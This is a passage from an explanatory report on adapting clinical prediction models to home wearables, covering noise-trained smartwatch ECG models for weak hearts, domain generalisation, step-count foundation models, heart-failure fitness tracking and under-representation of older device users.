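If someone with a healthy level of 75 had already been ill when they bought the watch, their baseline would be 52. The personal model would treat the illness as normal and might flag recovery as a problem. Labels may not prevent this, because a patient whose walking has slowly deteriorated may label it as normal, and fine-tuning would then train the model to classify it that way. Frequent updates create a similar risk for a disease that develops after monitoring starts, because each update can build a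 little of the decline into the baseline. The ten-day baseline in the military infection system has the same weakness, over days rather than months.

Testing the model on later data from the same person can't detect the error, since the patient is still ill and the data are still labelled the same way. An independent clinical assessment at the start would help, as would a baseline from a period when the person was known to be well. The developer can also keep running the shared model alongside the personal one. If the shared model predicts a high risk and the personal model doesn't, the person may just be unusual, or the personal model may have learned their illness as normal, so the disagreement is a reason for a clinical check.

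## Training for the home from the start

Recalibration and fine-tuning start from a finished model, but a developer can also prepare for the home during training, by simulating home conditions in clinical data, training on several different datasets, or collecting the training data in daily life. Simulated noise protects a model well against noise but not against other differences between devices. When researchers compared methods on intensive-care data, those designed for learning from several datasets did no better than ordinary training. Data from daily life look more promising, but most published gains are higher average scores, which don't show that a model works unchanged in a new setting.

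### Adding noise and removing channels

Noise in a recording doesn't change whether the patient has a weak heart, so a developer can add noise to a hospital recording, keep its outcome label, and train the model on both versions. The model then learns to rely less on the parts of the signal that noise destroys.

Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography*, did this with 385,601 hospital ECGs from 116,210 patients. Each ECG had a matching heart ultrasound, and the task was to detect an ejection fraction below 40%, which means that the main pumping chamber pushes out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. They kept only lead I, the view that a watch records. One model trained on the ordinary recordings. For the other, the training program added random noise to some ECGs each time it loaded them, at one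 of four strengths and in one of four frequency bands:

| Band | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| 3–12 Hz | Tremor |
| 12–50 Hz | Slower muscle activity |
| 50–100 Hz | Movement of the electrodes, mains interference |
| 100–150 Hz | Faster muscle activity, mains interference |

The researchers then tested both models on ECGs with recorded noise that neither model was trained on. The table shows results with twice as much noise as signal. To measure specificity, they set each model's threshold to reach 90% sensitivity on clean recordings.

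| Noise added to the test ECGs | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, noise-trained model | Specificity, ordinary model | Specificity, noise-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 69% | 68% |
| Slow drift of the trace | 0.80 | 0.88 | 16% | 63% |
| Muscle activity | 0.81 | 0.87 | 21% | 61% |
| Electrode movement | 0.79 | 0.86 | 8% | 40% |
| Noise from a portable device | 0.72 | 0.87 | 13% | 52% |

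Training with noise barely lowered the AUROC on clean recordings and prevented most of the loss on noisy ones. The specificities are less reassuring. With noise from the portable device, the ordinary model flagged 87% of people without the condition, and the noise-trained model flagged 48%, up from 32% on clean recordings. The noise-trained model still ranked people well, so a different threshold for noisy recordings might prevent many of these false positives.

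The test covers only noise, because the patients, electrodes and hardware all came from the hospital. The portable-device noise came from a single 30-second recording.

Removing channels during training prepares a model for a sensor that falls off or that the home device lacks. Suppose two sensors both measure how far a person's breathing rate is from its usual level, with error standard deviations of 1 and 2 breaths a minute. The most precise weighted average gives the better sensor 80% of the weight and the other 20%. If the better sensor comes off at home and the software fills the gap with zero, a true rise of 5 breaths a minute will appear as a rise of 1. A model trained with the better channel sometimes blanked out, and given a marker for missing channels, can learn to give the remaining sensor full weight. Its estimates will then be right on average, with an error standard deviation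 of 2 breaths a minute, compared with 0.9 when both sensors work.

### Results on real devices

*From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) reviews four tests for weak hearts that used ECGs from watches or from a digital stethoscope that also records an ECG. In all four, a weak heart meant an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

| Device and setting | People | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
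| Galaxy Watch and Apple Watch, two recording positions | 755 | 0.93 |
| Apple Watch, recorded by patients outside the clinic (prospective) | 421 | 0.89 |
| Digital stethoscope, ECG from the best single position (prospective) | 1,050 | 0.85 |
| Digital stethoscope, ECG and heart sounds | 2,960 | 0.85 |

So a single lead from a portable device carries enough information to detect weak hearts. But these figures can't show how much training with noise contributes, because that would require comparing the same model trained with and without noise. The test outside the clinic is the closest to home use, but only 16 of its 421 participants had a weak heart, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.82 to 0.95. In the test of 755 people, fewer than a quarter of those flagged had the condition.

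A later model from Yale was also trained with simulated noise and was designed to detect several structural heart diseases. *AI Tool Uses Smartwatch ECG to Detect Structural Heart Disease* reports that it scored 92% on single-lead ECGs from hospital equipment and 88% on watch ECGs from 600 patients. Particle News' *Yale AI uses smartwatch ECGs to detect structural heart disease* reports that about 5% of these patients, or about 30 people, had confirmed disease. If the scores are AUROCs, that few cases would give the 88% a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so the model may have done as well on watch ECGs as on hospital ones, or clearly worse. The patients recorded their watch ECGs on the day they came for a heart ultrasound, so the study tested the watch but not its use at home.

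Changing the device can reduce a model's accuracy more than changing the hospital. El-Medany and colleagues describe a comparison by Lin and others (2026) of models trained on lead I from clinical ECGs. Moving to another hospital lowered AUROC by less than 0.03. For detecting weak hearts, moving to an Apple Watch lowered it from about 0.88 to 0.82, and moving to the QOCA ECG102D lowered it to 0.75. Fine-tuning on each device raised these to 0.85 and 0.86. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore recoverable from the recordings, and a better simulation of the device might have recovered some of it without new outcome data. Such a simulation would have to include the device's filtering and electrodes as well as noise.

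Performance on hospital recordings can also be a poor guide to whether training has gone well. Jang and Lee trained a model to detect weak hearts using only standard lead I recordings. Its performance trended upward on standard recordings but fluctuated on Apple and Galaxy watch recordings. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on hospital data may therefore choose the wrong one for a watch.

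FindATrial's *Home based heart check using single lead ECG* describes a more direct test, which was due to recruit patients at five hospitals in Taiwan between March and June 2026 and use recordings from Apple Watches and QOCA devices. Recordings with poor signal quality are to be excluded, which makes the model easier to assess but removes the recordings for which training a model to handle noise matters most.

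### Learning what several datasets share

Domain generalisation means training on several sources so that a model works on one it has never seen. Unlike unsupervised adaptation, it uses no data from the target, so a developer can do it before anyone takes a device home. The ordinary approach pools the sources and minimises the average error over all recordings, while special methods minimise a different quantity.

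One family adds a penalty:

training objective = average error + λ × difference between sources

The penalty can target differences between datasets in how the model's internal features are distributed, which CORAL can measure, or in how those features relate to the outcome. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for consistency. In the wristband data described earlier, jerky movement was associated with stress in WESAD but not in Stress-Predict, so a penalty on differing relationships would push a model trained on both to rely less on movement.

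Penalising differences in distribution is riskier. Suppose 40% of patients in one source have atrial fibrillation and 5% in another. A feature that detected the arrhythmia perfectly would differ between the sources by the same amount, so the penalty would treat it as unstable and discourage the model from using it.

The other family minimises the error in whichever source the model handles worst. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recordings from three sources and must choose between two models:

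| Error rate | Hospital A, 800 recordings | Hospital B, 150 recordings | Home pilot, 50 recordings | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 10.9% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 14% | 16% | 12.5% |

Pooled training selects model 1, which has the lower average error. Worst-group training selects model 2, because its highest group error is 16%, compared with 30% for model 1. If the eventual users resemble the pilot group, model 2 is much better. But a source can also have a high error because its labels are bad, as home labels often are. No model can reduce that error much, so worst-group training would reduce accuracy on other sources for little benefit.

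In 2022, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested such methods against changes over time, using data on intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. The models predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. When models were trained on data from 2008–2010, performance fell most on sepsis, with AUROC dropping by up to 0.090 in later years. Among 100 consecutive patients, 11 with sepsis, the decline from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019 meant one more missed case.

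The researchers then trained on 2008–2016 and tested on 2017–2019. Neither domain generalisation nor unsupervised adaptation, which also used unlabelled data from the test years, made the models more robust than ordinary pooled training on the 2008–2016 data. One possible reason is that data from three earlier periods at a single hospital reveal little about later changes. The result doesn't rule out a benefit when models move from clinic to home, which is a different kind of shift, but any special method should be shown to outperform pooled training.

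Pooling data from several trials does not always improve prediction in a new one. In the schizophrenia trials that Chekroud and colleagues analysed, models trained on four trials predicted remission in the fifth no better than models trained on one.

A more modest aim is to train for a broad population rather than every possible one. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* does this for models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after liver surgery. The method sorts training patients into brackets by predicted risk and compares each bracket's share of patients with the share expected from a published meta-analysis. If a high-risk bracket holds half the training patients but should hold a quarter, each patient in it counts half as much in training. The same method could weight hospital patients so that their mix of risks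 is closer to the general public's.

Across six surgical centres, this weighting improved calibration in most settings but barely changed how well the models ranked patients. The researchers suggest that a hospital choosing among existing models use one developed on patients with a recurrence rate similar to its own. Calibration was better when the rates were closer, and among patients treated by surgery alone, the rank correlation between the gap in rates and the calibration error was about 0.8. Comparing outcome rates therefore worked better here than in the blood-clot example, where the rates were similar but the error was large. But all six centres treated the same disease with the same operation, and the comparisons reuse the same few cohorts.

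### Training on data from daily life

The most direct way to avoid moving a model from clinic to home is to train it on home data. Stojchevska and colleagues recognised activities much more accurately by training on home data than by training on filmed activities. The obstacle is that labels are scarce at home.

Foundation models try to get round this. A foundation model is a large network that first learns general patterns from unlabelled data, after which developers reuse it for many different predictions. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, built one called StepFM from step counts alone:

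1. They took minute-by-minute step counts for about 14,000 people in NHANES, a US health survey whose participants wore a motion sensor on the wrist for a week.
2. The network learned to predict the next hour's steps from the hours before, and to reproduce summaries such as the amount of sedentary time.
3. They froze the network and trained a small additional network on labelled data to predict each of 21 health conditions, most of them self-reported.

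StepFM had an average AUROC of 0.732. The best rival foundation model, NormWear, scored 0.708, and a logistic regression on 99 hand-made summaries of the same step data scored 0.707. Most of the information about these conditions in the step data was therefore available without a foundation model. The evaluation also didn't include a comparison with age and sex alone, although heart failure and stroke are much more common in older people, who tend to walk less.

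Wu and colleagues tested a change of sensor position on 7,455 people from the 2005–2006 survey, who wore the sensor at the waist. StepFM scored 0.684 and NormWear 0.664. The small additional networks were trained on labelled waist data, so neither score shows how well a wrist model would perform at the waist without retraining.

The 2005–2006 survey covered 19 of the 21 conditions. Averaging the published wrist results over the same 19 allows a fairer comparison:

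| Mean AUROC, 19 conditions | Wrist | Waist, with waist labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFM | 0.735 | 0.684 | −0.051 |
| NormWear | 0.711 | 0.664 | −0.047 |

StepFM scored higher than the comparison model at both sensor positions, but its score fell by about as much when the sensor moved, so the results don't show that it transfers better. The loss can't be attributed to sensor position alone, because the waist data also came from different people, were collected several years earlier, and included fewer labelled examples. The logistic regression was not tested on the waist data, so it is unclear whether a foundation model was necessary there.

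The other two tests of StepFM were small and also used target labels. Among 44 people with multiple sclerosis in Switzerland who wore Fitbits, its mean AUROC was 0.777, against 0.677 for the best competing model. Among 72 people in Britain, it scored 0.682 against 0.667, and the competing model did better on three of the eight conditions. Labels still mattered when the main network was frozen. In the original survey, AUROC for gout was 0.75 with all the training labels but 0.44, worse than chance, with a tenth of them.

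One of the comparison models, Pulse-PPG, was trained on optical pulse recordings from people's daily lives. It had the lowest average score at both the wrist and the waist. This is weak evidence about the value of training on field data, because Pulse-PPG was built for pulse signals but was given step counts here. A fair test would train one copy of a network on clinic data and another on an equal amount of field data of the same type, then run both at home without new labels.

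Home data can also supplement clinical data. *Beyond the Clinic* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined health records with Fitbit data from All of Us, a large US research programme, to predict ten conditions. Adding the Fitbit data improved AUROC by 8.5% on average. This is evidence that wearables add information, but because training and test participants came from the same programme, it does not show that the models would work on other people or devices. The gain may also be somewhat inflated. In the 2025 version of the paper, the main comparison for each condition is between the best of several combined models and the best of only two models that used records alone, which gives the combined models more chances to score well by luck.

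### Heart failure in daily life

UHN's *Smartwatches detect early heart failure risk* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, in which 217 people with heart failure wore an Apple Watch for three months while keeping to their usual routines. A model used their heart rate, activity and blood oxygen to estimate each person's cardiopulmonary fitness every day. The estimates closely matched the reference standard, a formal exercise test that participants took in the clinic at the beginning and end of the study.

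This design avoids a problem in many home studies, where labels depend on diaries or memory. But each person had only two exercise tests in about 90 days, so a model that could tell fit people from unfit ones would match both tests fairly well, even if it missed changes between them.

The link with later events is better evidence that the daily changes are clinically meaningful. People whose estimated fitness fell by at least 10% had more than three times the risk of unplanned care. The researchers examined clinical events including hospital admissions, emergency visits and treatment with intravenous furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid (HospiMedica, *Wearable AI Tool Predicts Hospitalization Risk in Heart Failure*, 2026).

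A warning based on a threefold difference in risk can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have such a fall in fitness, and 15% of them then need unplanned care, compared with 5% of the other 700. Warning all 300 would precede 45 of the 80 events, but the other 255 people warned would have no event.

The researchers also tested the approach on 193 people with heart failure in the United States who wore a different device. Falls in fitness were again associated with higher risk and appeared about three weeks before the events. This supports the idea that declining fitness precedes hospital care, but UHN doesn't say whether the model ran unchanged on the second device, so the result may not show that a finished model can move between devices. Apple supplied 200 phones and watches, helped build the study's app and commented on the manuscript, while the research team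 led the design and analysis. According to UHN Research's *Smartwatches for Heart Health*, all the researchers are exploring a patent on the model.

### People who don't own a wearable

Smartwatch studies include too few older people, and research on wearables underrepresents other groups too. El-Medany and colleagues note that people who own wearables in the United States tend to be younger, richer and better educated than other people, and that there is little research on wearables in low- and middle-income countries. The age gap persists even among people who are ill. Doctors diagnose heart failure mainly in people over 65, but *Early Identification of Hospital Visit Risk in Heart Failure Using Wearable-Derived Data* points out that Fitbit users with heart disease in an All of Us study were notably younger.

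Device owners tend to be younger than the patients who need a prediction model, so a model that makes more errors in older people will seem more accurate among owners than it is among those patients. Giving older owners more weight in training could help, but only if they resemble older people without a device, and an 80-year-old who buys a smartwatch may be unusually healthy.

Rules about data quality can narrow the group further. *Beyond the Clinic* counted a day as valid only if it included at least four hours of recorded sleep, and required participants to have valid data on at least half their days over six months or more. These rules would probably have excluded anyone who regularly charged the watch overnight.

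If a study lends devices, participants don't have to buy their own. NHANES gave its participants sensors, and Apple supplied watches to the heart-failure researchers. People can still decline to take part or stop wearing the device, so the study also needs to record who did either, and how ill they were.

Even when a group is well represented, one threshold may not suit everyone. On clean hospital ECGs, the noise-trained model of Khunte and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.88 in Black patients and 0.89 in white patients. Among patients without a weak heart, however, the model used the same threshold for everyone and wrongly flagged 40% of Black patients and 33% of white patients, and 39% of people aged 65 or over and 27% of younger people. Other illnesses may explain part of these differences. Researchers needed an ultrasound result for every patient to find them. They would have to collect such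 results specially for groups that rarely own a watch.
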